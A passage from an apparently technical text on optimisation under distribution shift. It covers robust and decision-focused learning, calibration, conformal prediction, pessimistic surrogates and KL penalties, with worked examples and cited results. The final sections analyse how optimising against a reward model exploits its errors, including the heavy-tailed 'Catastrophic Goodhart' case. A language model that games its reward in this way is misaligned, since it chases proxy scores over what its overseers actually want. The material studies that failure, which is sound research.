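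Wen and Yang tested the method on forecasts of emissions from electricity generation. They trained on 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024, and tested on 14 datasets from other years or from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Training method | Average of 14 test sets | Worst test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
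| KL ball | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Extra data from a diffusion model, no worst case | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| KL ball with a generative model | 0.0259 | 0.0820 |
| Wasserstein ball inside a generative model | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

GAS-DRO had the lowest error on every test set, but adding generated data without searching for a worst case achieved about three fifths of GAS-DRO's average improvement. GAS-DRO also reduced the error by 74% on the test set closest to the training data, so part of the benefit probably comes from making better use of a small dataset rather than from protection against shift. The 2025 paper reports the same figures for its diffusion version, so it is not an independent replication.

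The results also show that a shift further from the training data is not necessarily more harmful. The 2021 data from Queensland lay further from the training data than the 2024 data, with Wasserstein distances of 0.31 and 0.22, but GAS-DRO's error was 0.019 on the 2021 data and 0.045 on the 2024 data.

### Robust decision-focused learning

Decision-focused learning, which trains a forecast on the quality of the resulting decisions, can use an ambiguity set too. If the model *h* predicts costs *h(v)* from features *v*, and y*(h(v)) is the decision that would be best under that prediction, robust training solves

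minimise over h the maximum over q in B of E_q[f(y*(h(v)), c)],

where *c* is the true cost and *f* the loss from the decision.

Wen, Fan and Yang (2026), in *3D-Learning*, apply this to a cloud operator that must reserve computing capacity for a language model before knowing demand. Too little capacity degrades the service, and too much wastes energy. They trained a forecasting model on records of conversations from 2023 and tested it on seven datasets, which included programming requests and records from 2024. Their own method uses a diffusion model for the ambiguity set. The table gives regret as a percentage of the best possible result.

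| Training method | New data, almost no shift | Average of seven test sets | Worst test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision-focused | 13.0 | 36.3 | 68.3 |
| Wasserstein ball | 6.8 | 33.5 | 68.9 |
| KL ball | 8.0 | 26.1 | 50.7 |
| Extra data with random gaps | 9.7 | 27.7 | 52.2 |
| Diffusion ambiguity set | 5.2 | 16.4 | 31.4 |

The diffusion set again did best throughout, and again helped even without a shift. The Wasserstein ball was slightly worse than no protection on two of the test sets, so a robust method can fail to help in the conditions its user chose it for. The seven test sets overlap because three of them mix data from the others.

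Replacing the decision loss with squared error in the diffusion method made decisions about 6% worse on average, although it improved them on three of the seven datasets. Most of the improvement over ordinary decision-focused training therefore came from the diffusion-based training rather than the decision loss.

Wen and colleagues got the best average result with a radius of about ε = 0.03, and worse results with smaller or larger radii. They chose this value using validation datasets, and an owner can do the same only if she has data that resemble the coming shift. The experiments on generative sets all come from one research group, and tests by other groups would show how much the results depend on this group's choices.

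### Policies for uncertain transition models

A planner may know only roughly how likely each action is to lead to each state. A robust decision process gives each state *s* and action *a* a set P(s, a) of possible transition probabilities and computes

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ],

where *r* is the reward and γ the discount factor. The planner picks the best action on the assumption that the transition probabilities are the worst in the set.

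Suppose a robot again earns 1 for each step before it falls, with γ = 0.99. It has tried gait A only briefly and gait B many times.

| Gait | Estimated chance of a fall per step | Plausible range | Estimated value | Worst value | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0–3% | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| B | 1% | 0.5–1.5% | 50 | 40 | 67 |

An ordinary planner picks gait A, and a robust planner picks gait B because its worst value is higher. Rigter also studies minimax regret, a less pessimistic criterion that compares a policy in each possible world with the best policy for that world. Gait A can fall short of gait B by at most 67 − 25 = 42, while gait B can fall short of gait A by 100 − 40 = 60, so a planner using minimax regret picks gait A.

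Treating every state separately keeps the computation simple but adds pessimism. If a robot does not know how slippery a floor is, the worst case can make each tile slippery or rough, whichever is worse at that moment, even though the whole floor has the same surface. Rigter also explains that robust planning guards against epistemic uncertainty about the model but not against ordinary bad luck, because it still averages over the chance events within each possible world. He therefore also optimises the conditional value at risk, which is the average over, say, the worst 10% of outcomes. This is equivalent to a worst case over an ambiguity set containing every distribution whose importance weights never exceed 10.

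With a learned simulator, the uncertainty set can contain every simulator that fits the recorded data. Rigter's method, RAMBO, trains the simulator against the policy so that the simulator predicts poor results for actions outside the data. Other methods subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the simulator's uncertainty.

### Ambiguity sets and the optimiser's own shift

An ambiguity set around the training inputs can cover some of the distribution shift an optimiser causes, but the radius it needs depends on how hard the optimiser searches. Suppose a reward model badly overrates 10% of a language model's answers. Picking the answer it scores highest out of ten moves the distribution by 1.4 nats, and a KL ball of that radius includes distributions in which up to 81% of answers are overrated. With 27 or more answers to pick from, the ball needed includes distributions in which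 every answer is overrated, so the guarantee no longer limits the share of overrated answers.

A search for high scores can make this worst case likely. If 10% of answers are overrated and these have the highest scores, the best-scoring of ten random draws is overrated unless all ten miss that group. The probability is therefore 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With 27 draws it is 94%. This weakens the objection that robust methods prepare for unlikely disasters.

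Placing the uncertainty on the relation between choices and outcomes, as robust decision processes do, works better. The uncertainty set can then stay fixed while the worst case gets worse as the optimiser moves away from the data. In the umbrella shop, the model predicts 76 sales at 12 euros, the highest recorded price. If the owner assumes that each further euro reduces sales by between 2 and 8, the worst-case takings at a higher price are price × (76 − 8 × (price − 12)). These fall as soon as the price passes 12, so the program stays at 12 euros instead of choosing 25.

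If the owner assumes that each extra euro reduces sales by at most 4, the program sets the price at 15.50 euros and guarantees takings of at least 961. Actual takings at 16 euros are 880, less than the 900 at 12, because sales fall by about 5 per euro between those prices. *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2006) describes its subject as handling "uncertain-but-bounded" data, and the guarantee depends on that bound. The owner cannot tell from records at 8 to 12 euros whether the right limit is 4 or 8, so she needs other evidence, such as sales at a more expensive shop.

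## Uncertainty estimates under shift

A robust method needs a limit on how wrong the model may be, which could come from an estimate of the model's uncertainty. The umbrella shop's sales forecasts are uncertain for two reasons. At 10 euros, daily sales vary with a standard deviation of about 10 umbrellas, and more records would not reduce this variation. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) calls such noise in the outcome aleatoric uncertainty. At 25 euros the shop has no records, so even the average is unknown. This uncertainty is epistemic, and a few weeks of sales at that price would remove most of it. A model that estimates only the noise gives ±10 umbrellas at both prices.

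An uncertainty estimate can be used to rank inputs by the model's likely error or to predict the size of that error. Suppose a shop forecasts umbrella sales for three days, with estimated errors of 1, 2 and 3 umbrellas and actual errors of 10, 20 and 30. The estimates rank the days correctly but are ten times too small. The shop needs the size of the error to decide how much spare stock to keep, whereas an engineer who wants to discard the riskiest tenth of her designs needs only the ranking. In Singh's audit of the ANYmal D simulator, ensemble disagreement ranked errors much better than it predicted their size.

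### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b of the N predictions fall in group *b*. If 600 predictions have an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 80%, and another 400 have 60% and 65%, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. For numerical predictions, the corresponding test is interval coverage. Intervals that claim 90% should contain 90% of the true outcomes.

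A well-calibrated estimate is not necessarily useful for ranking. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model is perfectly calibrated but uninformative if it predicts the overall frequency of the outcome for every case.

### Gaussian processes and ensembles

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function's values as jointly normal, with a correlation that falls as inputs move apart. A common choice for two inputs at distance *d* is k = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where the length scale ℓ expresses how smooth the function is. If the prior mean is *m* and the prior standard deviation *s*, one exact measurement y₀ at distance *d* gives

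mean = m + k(y₀ − m)  and  standard deviation = s√(1 − k²).

At the measured point, *k* is 1 and the uncertainty is zero. Far from that point, *k* approaches 0 and both figures return to their prior values.

Suppose the shop's owner expects takings of 800 euros at any price, with a standard deviation of 300, and has measured 900 at a price of 12. The table shows the resulting estimates for a price of 25, where the true takings are 250.

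| Length scale | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 euros | 800 | 300 | 210 to 1,390 |
| 20 euros | 880 | 180 | 540 to 1,230 |

Only the first interval contains the true value. Records from 8 to 12 euros can't show whether the takings stay equally smooth beyond that range, so the width of the interval at 25 euros depends on the assumption that they do.

Kim and colleagues describe the uncertainty estimates of Gaussian processes as principled, but computation time grows with the cube of the number of records, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long. Engineers with large datasets often instead use ensembles of neural networks or dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and compares the predictions. Kim and colleagues warn that these estimates can be less reliable.

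The members of an ensemble start from different random parameters or learn from different samples. They tend to agree where the data constrain them and to differ elsewhere. For members f_m with average prediction f̄ and true outcome *y*,

average of (f_m − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (f_m − f̄)².

The last term is the spread, the only term observable before the outcome is known. An error shared by all members affects (f̄ − y)² but not the spread.

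For instance, the shop could fit a straight line to each of many resampled copies of 1,000 daily records. At a price of 25 euros, the lines predict sales of about 50 umbrellas, with a standard deviation of only about 4, although the true figure is 10. The predictions are similar because every model is restricted to a straight line. Ensemble members that use the same features can also share errors.

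### Calibration measured under shift

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They distorted the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways at five strengths, and also tested text and advertising data. Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the shift grew. Ensembles of ten separately trained networks did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did not help at medium to strong shifts, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone.

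Temperature scaling did well on ordinary test data but badly under shift. It divides a classifier's raw scores by one number, the temperature, chosen on held-out data to correct the average confidence. Suppose a two-class model is 95% confident and 90% accurate. A temperature of 1.34 lowers its confidence to 90%. If a shift then reduces accuracy to 60% while the raw confidence falls only to 93%, the same temperature gives 87%, which is 27 points too high. On the advertising data, temperature scaling gave worse probabilities under shift than no correction.

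Those networks were small by present standards, but newer ones have the same problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, most of them large pretrained networks, on satellite and aerial images. It kept each encoder unchanged, trained a simple classifier on its features, and then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under medium cloud and 15% under the heaviest. Accuracy had to fall because the heaviest cloud covers the whole image, but a calibrated classifier's confidence would have fallen too. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

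| Encoders pretrained on | Clean images | Medium cloud | Medium cloud, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

Nearly all the classifiers became overconfident under cloud. An encoder's calibration on clean images barely predicted its calibration under medium cloud, with a rank correlation of 0.07. When cloud covered the image, the satellite encoders' features changed less than those of the other encoders, which may be why confidence stayed high. Lehmann and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, because the two groups also differ in size and design, and one encoder with similarly stable features was the least overconfident.

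Ensembles helped only partly here, and for one encoder they made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. This is consistent with the 2019 result, because the five ensemble members here were simple classifiers on the same features, whereas Ovadia and colleagues mostly retrained whole networks. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. An owner who expects mostly clear skies might not accept that trade-off.

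Ranking predictions by confidence also failed under corruption. On clean images, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on the rest. This gain shrank towards zero as the corruption grew, because many of the errors had high confidence.

The direction of miscalibration can also change between datasets. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested two models that answer questions about images. The smaller model, SmolVLM2-500M, was overconfident on one set of questions, with an ECE of 0.228. It was underconfident on pictures from the COCO collection, where it was right 92.2% of the time but its confidence was mostly between 37% and 63%, for an ECE of 0.431, so a single temperature cannot correct both. The larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave a confidence of about 99.9% to every answer on the first set, which is useless for ranking, though this may be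 partly due to how the researchers computed confidence.

*CALIBER* (2026) trains language models to estimate their chance of being right, both before and after reasoning. Training on mathematics problems also improved calibration on two sets of science and general-knowledge questions, but gaps between confidence and accuracy remained.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build intervals with guaranteed coverage. For 90% intervals, the simplest version works like this:

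1. Fit the model and freeze it.
2. Take 99 records that played no part in the fitting and compute the absolute error |y − f(x)| on each.
3. Sort the errors and call the 90th smallest *e*.
4. For a new input, give the interval from f(x) − e to f(x) + e.

With the new case's error included, there are 100 errors. If the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and therefore no larger than *e*. This holds however inaccurate the model is, because larger errors only make the interval wider.

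The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of calibration records. For a particular set of 99 records, the true coverage usually lies between about 83% and 95%.

An engineer can use the error divided by the ensemble's spread instead of the plain error. If the 90th smallest of these ratios is 3, the interval is the prediction plus or minus three times the spread. The spread then determines which predictions get wider intervals, and the calibration records set the multiplier. Fannjiang and colleagues note that the guarantee holds for any such score, and that a better score gives smaller intervals.

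*Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari, 2025) combines five networks, trained on part of a database of 150,000 simulated cases, with intervals meant to contain all 14 relevant outputs at once in 95% of cases. The intervals did so for 94.7% of ordinary test cases. On a deliberately shifted test set, coverage was 91.1%, even though the calibration accounted for distance from the training data.

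In one study, researchers searched 16,384 wing shapes, selected 20 of the best and simulated each at three speeds. The model's uncertainty intervals contained the simulated result in 58 of the 60 cases. The search accepted only shapes close to the training data, and the average prediction error on the selected wings was almost the same as on ordinary test cases. The result is therefore encouraging for searches that stay close to the training data, but it does not show that the intervals would hold further away. The same simulator produced the training data and the test results, so the test could not detect errors in the simulator itself.

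### Importance weights

The guarantee averages over all cases, so coverage changes when the mix of cases changes. Suppose half the shop's days are wet, and the forecast errors on dry days are all smaller than those on wet days. If 50 of the 99 calibration errors come from dry days and 49 from wet ones, the 90th smallest error is the 40th smallest wet-day error. The interval covers every dry day and 80% of wet days, or 90% overall. In a year with 80% wet days, coverage falls to 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 80 = 84%.

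*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the guarantee by weighting each calibration error by its importance weight, which in the rainy year is 0.4 for dry days and 1.6 for wet days. A new wet day brings the total weight to 50 × 0.4 + 49 × 1.6 + 1.6 = 100. The new day's error is still unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. Counting up from the smallest error, the interval must extend to the error at which the accumulated weight reaches 90. The dry days contribute 20, and the wet days contribute at least the remaining 70 once their 44th smallest error is included. The wider interval covers 88% of wet days and 90.4% of all days.

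*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a similar construction for label shift. Both constructions require a known density ratio and assume that the rest of the relationship stays the same, so neither helps when a kiosk opens across the street and changes that relationship.

Weights become a problem when the distributions barely overlap. If only 1% of the recorded days were wet, each wet day would have a weight of 80. With 99 calibration records, about one of them wet, a new wet day would carry 44% of the total weight. The known errors could not make up 90% of the total, so the interval would be infinite. The shop would need about 720 calibration records to get a finite interval. Even when the intervals are finite, *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that weighting lowers the effective sample size, so the actual coverage varies more.

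A badly estimated ratio can produce a narrow interval with poor coverage, which is more dangerous than an infinite interval that makes the lack of data obvious. In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) choose weights that make the calibration inputs resemble the new inputs on average, and they limit how large any weight can be. A selective version applies the correction only where the two distributions overlap enough, which may exclude the designs that an optimiser would rank highest. The researchers report that in tests on predicting molecular properties, their approach more than halved the gap between promised and actual coverage compared with existing methods.

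### Intervals for designs the model chose

Under feedback covariate shift, the importance weights depend on the training data, so the weighted method above has no guarantee if it uses those same data for calibration. For example, a measurement of one protein that is too high by chance can raise the model's predictions for similar proteins and lead the search to them.

Fannjiang and colleagues extend conformal prediction to this case. To decide whether a fitness value *y* belongs in the interval for a new design, their method does the following:

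1. Add the design to the *n* training records as if its measured fitness were *y*.
2. Leave out each of the n + 1 cases in turn, refit the model to the others, and compute the error on the case left out.
3. Calculate how probable the search would have been to choose that case if it had used the refitted model. Divide by the case's training density to get its weight.
4. Keep *y* if the design's error is no larger than the weighted 90th percentile of all n + 1 errors.

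The method repeats these steps for every value of *y* on a grid. With 96 records and 111 grid values, this means fitting 97 × 111 = 10,767 models. For ridge regression and Gaussian processes, the predictions change linearly with *y*, so 97 fits are enough. An engineer with plenty of data can instead hold out calibration records and use ordinary weights. These weights can be exact if she knows how the training sequences arose and samples her designs from an explicit formula.

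In their first experiment, Fannjiang and colleagues used a dataset with the measured brightness of all 8,192 combinations of two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. They fitted a ridge regression to 96, 192 or 384 of these and drew a design with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted fitness), so a larger λ made the search more aggressive. Across 2,000 repetitions of each setting for blue fluorescence, the 90% intervals never covered more than 92.4% of the outcomes, so they were not much more conservative than intended.

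The intervals were valid but wide. With λ = 6 and 96 or 192 records, many contained the entire range of brightness in the dataset and so gave the engineer no information. For red fluorescence, raising λ above 2 made it less likely that the whole interval lay above the brightness of a natural parent protein, even though the predicted brightness kept rising. Ordinary covariate-shift weights, which ignore the feedback, often gave even wider intervals here.

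The second experiment concerned the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The researchers had over 8.5 million labelled sequences, so they trained a neural network and kept 10,000 sequences for calibration. Coverage stayed close to 90% at every λ from 1 to 7. Up to λ = 4, almost no intervals were infinite, but at λ = 7 more than 17% were. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest choosing λ based on this trade-off, and consider 4 or 5 acceptable here.

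Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformal Policy Control* that the intervals' guarantee applies to a fixed way of choosing designs, and that using the intervals to select among several ways invalidates it. With five settings of λ and independent 90% intervals, the chance that all five intervals are correct is 59%. Picking the setting whose interval has the highest lower end favours intervals that are too high, which is the optimiser's curse again. An engineer can still use the intervals to choose λ, then recalibrate on records not used in the choice.

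*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* extends the method to repeated rounds of design, provided the relation between designs and outcomes stays the same.

### Coverage over time

If outcomes keep arriving, a simpler method can adjust the intervals without knowing what has shifted. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) replaces the fixed miss rate of 10% with a setting α_t that changes after every prediction:

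α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(0.1 − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α by 0.045 and widens the next interval, while a hit raises it by 0.005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

Adding up the updates over *T* rounds shows that the average miss rate differs from 10% by |α_(T+1) − α_1| / (γT). The setting α cannot move far below 0 or above 1, because the interval becomes infinite below 0 and empty above 1, and the next update moves α back. If α starts at 0.1, coverage over 1,000 days is within 1.9 percentage points of 90%, however the data change.

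This guarantee doesn't require exchangeability or a density ratio, but *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that it is weaker because it holds only on average over the whole stream. For a 90% target, infinite intervals on nine days out of ten and empty ones on the tenth would satisfy it. A shop could also have 95% coverage in dry months and 80% in wet ones. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods and adapts to changes in the speed of the shift, but converting these into coverage bounds requires a smoothness assumption.

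All these updates require observed outcomes. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) covers systems that never observe the outcome of a prediction they act on, and so must use some rounds to obtain a label instead of predicting. Over T rounds, its method uses a fraction T^(−1/3) of them for labels, or about one in ten when T is 1,000, and its shortfall in expected coverage shrinks at the same rate.

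A method that widens its prediction interval after outcomes fall outside it cannot help an engineer who must submit all her designs at once, because she has no outcomes to learn from. An umbrella shop sees its sales each day, but if its program raises the price from 12 to 25 euros overnight, the method can widen the interval only after the first day's sales at the new price have fallen outside it.

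## Keeping the optimiser near the training data

An engineer who must commit to a design or policy before seeing any outcomes can still restrain the optimiser. She can use pessimism, which lowers the proxy score of choices the model is uncertain about, or limit how far the search may move from the training data. Either way, she accepts a lower proxy score in exchange for a choice on which the model is more likely to be right.

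### A lower bound on the true value

Let f(x) be the true value of option *x* and g(x) its proxy score. Suppose the penalty u(x) is at least as large as the model's error, so that |g(x) − f(x)| ≤ u(x). The penalised score g(x) − u(x) is then never higher than the true value. If x̂ is the option with the highest penalised score, every other option *x* satisfies

f(x̂) ≥ g(x̂) − u(x̂) ≥ g(x) − u(x) ≥ f(x) − 2u(x).

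The first and last steps follow from the error bound, and the middle step holds because x̂ has the highest penalised score. So x̂ is nearly as good as any option the model predicts accurately, however wrong the model is elsewhere. Without the penalty, the possible loss also includes the model's error at the chosen option, and searching for high scores tends to select options where that error is large.

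For example, the umbrella shop can stay with supplier A, whose umbrellas it has sold for years, or switch to supplier B, which is new.

| Supplier | Predicted profit | Largest possible error | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 20 | 280 |
| B | 340 | 100 | 240 |

A pessimistic program picks A, which is certain to earn at least 280 euros. This choice gains the shop at least 30 euros if B would have earned 250, but loses it up to 160 if B would have earned 440.

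The penalty has to cover the errors of all the options, which becomes harder as the search widens. Suppose A is worth exactly 300 euros, while every new supplier is worth 250 and has an independent, normally distributed prediction error with a standard deviation of 50. A penalty of two standard deviations, or 100 euros, covers the overestimate for a single new supplier about 98% of the time. Among 100 new suppliers, the highest prediction averages about 375 euros, or 275 after the penalty, so the program usually stays with A. Among 10,000, it averages about 443, or 343 after the penalty, so the program usually switches to a worse supplier. Covering every overestimate with 95% probability takes a penalty of 3.3 standard deviations for 100 new suppliers and 4.4 for 10,000.

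### Uncertainty penalties in a learned simulator

A policy's value depends on a whole chain of predictions, so the penalty has to account for errors at every step. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from an exact formula for the difference between a policy's simulated and true values:

J_sim(π) − J_real(π) = γ E_sim[ Σ γ^t G(s_t, a_t) ].

Here G(s, a) is the error in the expected value of the next state from using the simulator's prediction rather than the real transition. The average is over simulated trajectories, so errors in places the policy never visits in the simulator do not matter. The simulation lemma instead uses the largest error anywhere.

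If each reward is between 0 and 1, G is at most the effective horizon *h* times the total variation distance between the predicted and real transitions. Let u(s, a) be an upper bound on that distance. If we subtract γh × u(s, a) from the reward at every step, the simulated value becomes a lower bound on the true value.

This bound can be far too cautious. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier γh is 99, so an error of one percentage point subtracts 0.99 from a reward that is at most 1. In the earlier gait example, the simulator swaps the two gaits' chances of falling. With the full penalty, the value is 0.5 for gait A and 1 for gait B. The true values are 100 and about 50, so both bounds are valid, but the planner still picks the worse gait. The model's error is equally large for both gaits, so the penalty doesn't favour the better one.

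The true error is unknown in practice, so Yu and colleagues estimate it from the variance that the learned model predicts, and they tune the multiplier. The guarantee then no longer holds, because the estimate can be too low. They report that MOPO substantially outperformed earlier methods on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded control data, and did well on two tasks whose data came from a different task. Pessimism may not explain all of this success, because in a preliminary test on two tasks, simulator-based training without any penalty did much better than a standard method that uses no simulator.

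*MOReL* (2020) describes a stricter method. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown, and sends any trajectory that reaches an unknown pair to a state called HALT, which has a large negative reward. In the practical rule given by *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a pair is unknown if the predictions of an ensemble differ by more than a threshold. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the two methods as otherwise similar.

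The difference matters when a good region lies beyond a short unfamiliar stretch. Suppose a robot earns 0.4 per step in one familiar room and 0.8 per step in another, and one unfamiliar step separates them. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 40. If the crossing earns nothing and carries a penalty of 5, moving is worth 0.99 × 80 − 5, or about 74. A robot trained with MOPO therefore crosses, while one trained with MOReL stays. MOReL's rule is better if the unfamiliar step is dangerous, for example if it would send the robot down a staircase.

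### Surrogates trained to give low predictions

Instead of subtracting a separate penalty, an engineer can build pessimism into the surrogate itself. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, let the optimiser find the designs whose predictions need lowering. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a recorded design and improve its predicted value by 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate.
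2. Adjust the surrogate to lower its prediction for the resulting design and raise its prediction for the recorded one.
3. In the same adjustment, reduce the squared error on the recorded design.

The final search also takes 50 steps, starting from the best recorded design, so it should stay in the region where training lowered the predictions. If *D* is the distribution of recorded designs and μ the distribution of designs that the search reaches, training minimises

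α(E_μ[g(x)] − E_D[g(x)]) + ½ E_D[(g(x) − y)²],

where α sets the strength of the pessimism. To see what this does, suppose that μ stays fixed and the surrogate can take any value at each design. Setting the derivative to zero gives

g(x) = y + α(1 − μ(x)/D(x)).

The ratio μ/D is an importance weight, with the search as the deployment distribution. With α = 0.5, the formula lowers the prediction by 1 for a design that the search reaches three times as often as it appears in the records, and raises it by 0.25 for one that the search reaches half as often. The formula sets no lower limit on predictions for designs outside the records, so only the network's tendency to predict similar values for similar designs keeps those predictions from falling indefinitely.

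If α is too large, the recorded designs look better than everything else and the search cannot leave them, but if it is too small, the surrogate may still overrate unfamiliar designs. Trabucco and colleagues therefore limit how far the average prediction for the optimised designs may exceed that for the recorded ones, and adjust α during training to stay within that limit. On a normalised scale, a limit of 0.5 worked for all their continuous tasks and 2.0 for all their discrete ones.

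They report the best result on four of seven tasks and an overall improvement by a factor of 1.16 over the best earlier method. They also prove, under several assumptions, that the surrogate does not overestimate designs near the data, but the proof does not cover designs further away.

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, object that conservative surrogates deal with only the small part of the unfamiliar region that a short gradient search reaches. They instead penalise surrogates whose average prediction changes a lot when their parameters change slightly. For small parameter changes of size ρ, the largest change in the average prediction is about ρ times the length of its gradient with respect to the parameters, which is easy to compute during training.

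Adding this penalty to existing offline optimisers improved results in most cases, by up to 9.6%. The argument for the penalty assumes that some small change to the surrogate's parameters would turn it into the true function. The shop's straight-line demand model does not meet this assumption. True sales fall by about 2 umbrellas per euro between 8 and 12 euros and by about 5 per euro above 12, so no straight line gives the right sales at 8, 12 and 25 euros.

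### Hard limits on distance

The simplest restraint is to reject any candidate that lies too far from the training data. Fath Lipaei and colleagues did this when searching for glider wings. They standardised 12 features of each wing and its flight conditions, measured the average distance to the 20 nearest training cases, and rejected any wing whose distance exceeded the 95th percentile for the calibration cases. The remaining wings also had to meet requirements for lift, stability and load at three speeds, which the team checked using the model's calibrated intervals instead of its point predictions.

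| Screening method | Wings accepted out of 16,384 |
|---|---|
| Average predictions instead of intervals | 9,409 |
| 90% intervals | 5,736 |
| 95% intervals, as used | 2,998 |
| 95% intervals without the distance limit | 3,077 |

The distance limit excluded only 79 wings that would otherwise have passed, so most of the restriction came from the intervals. All 20 wings that the researchers then simulated met the requirements. The pessimistic estimates of drag were safe but not excessive. For the wing with the least predicted drag, the upper bound was 29.8 newtons and the simulated drag was 27.2 newtons.

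The study therefore shows that cautious selection can produce reliable choices, but not how many acceptable designs it rejects. Switching from average predictions to 95% intervals removed 6,411 wings, and the study did not simulate them to find out how many would have met the requirements.

A hard limit on distance from the training data is easy to explain and check, and unlike a penalty, it holds however high the proxy score is. But it treats all designs inside the boundary alike, and the boundary depends on which features the engineer uses to measure distance and how the engineer scales them.

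### KL penalties towards a reference policy

For language models, the usual restraint is a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference policy, normally the model before optimisation. Training maximises the average proxy score minus λ KL(π ‖ π_ref). This penalty measures how far the whole policy has moved, but does not directly measure how uncertain the reward model is about any answer.

It can still provide a lower bound on the true value. Let ε be the proxy score of an answer minus its true value. The inequality behind the KL ball in robust optimisation also applies to this error:

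E_π[ε] ≤ λ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ log E_ref[exp(ε/λ)].

The last term depends on λ and the reference policy but not on the new policy. The penalised score minus this constant is therefore a lower bound on the true value, and maximising the penalised score also maximises this bound.

If the errors under the reference policy are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the constant is σ²/(2λ). With the λ that gives the tightest bound, the average overestimate is at most σ√(2 KL). Best-of-*n* sampling comes close to this bound when the answers differ only in their errors. For the best of ten answers, the KL divergence is 1.4 nats, so the bound is 1.67σ, while the actual average overestimate is 1.54σ.

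In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model to test whether a KL penalty improves the result of reinforcement learning. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was similar to that of stopping the training early. The researchers warned that this finding might depend on the training settings.

An owner who can measure true values during training could therefore stop at the best point. If she cannot measure them, the penalty may still be useful, because it keeps a long run from moving further and further from the training data. But she still has to choose the penalty's strength, which is as hard as choosing when to stop.

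### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The constant in the bound is finite only if very large errors are rare enough. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential function, then E_ref[exp(ε/λ)] is infinite at every λ and the bound gives no guarantee.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can then fail. Suppose that, under the reference policy, errors average zero and exceed any large value *t* with probability 1/t². A new policy gives answers with errors above *t* a total probability of 1/t and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Because their errors exceed *t*, these answers raise the average proxy score by at least 1. The table compares the KL divergence this requires with the KL divergence required when errors exceed *t* with probability exp(−t).

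| Error *t* | New probability of extreme answers | KL with heavy tail (nats) | KL with exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.99 |

With a heavy tail, the same gain requires less and less divergence as the errors become more extreme, because the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become, and this logarithm grows much more slowly than *t*. The construction works for a gain of any size, so no penalty strength prevents it. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the extreme answers are no better on average than the others, so the true value does not change.

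Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true values, weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true value. The gold score in Gao's experiments eventually fell, so at least one condition of this result probably failed there. The proxy's errors may have depended on the kind of answer.

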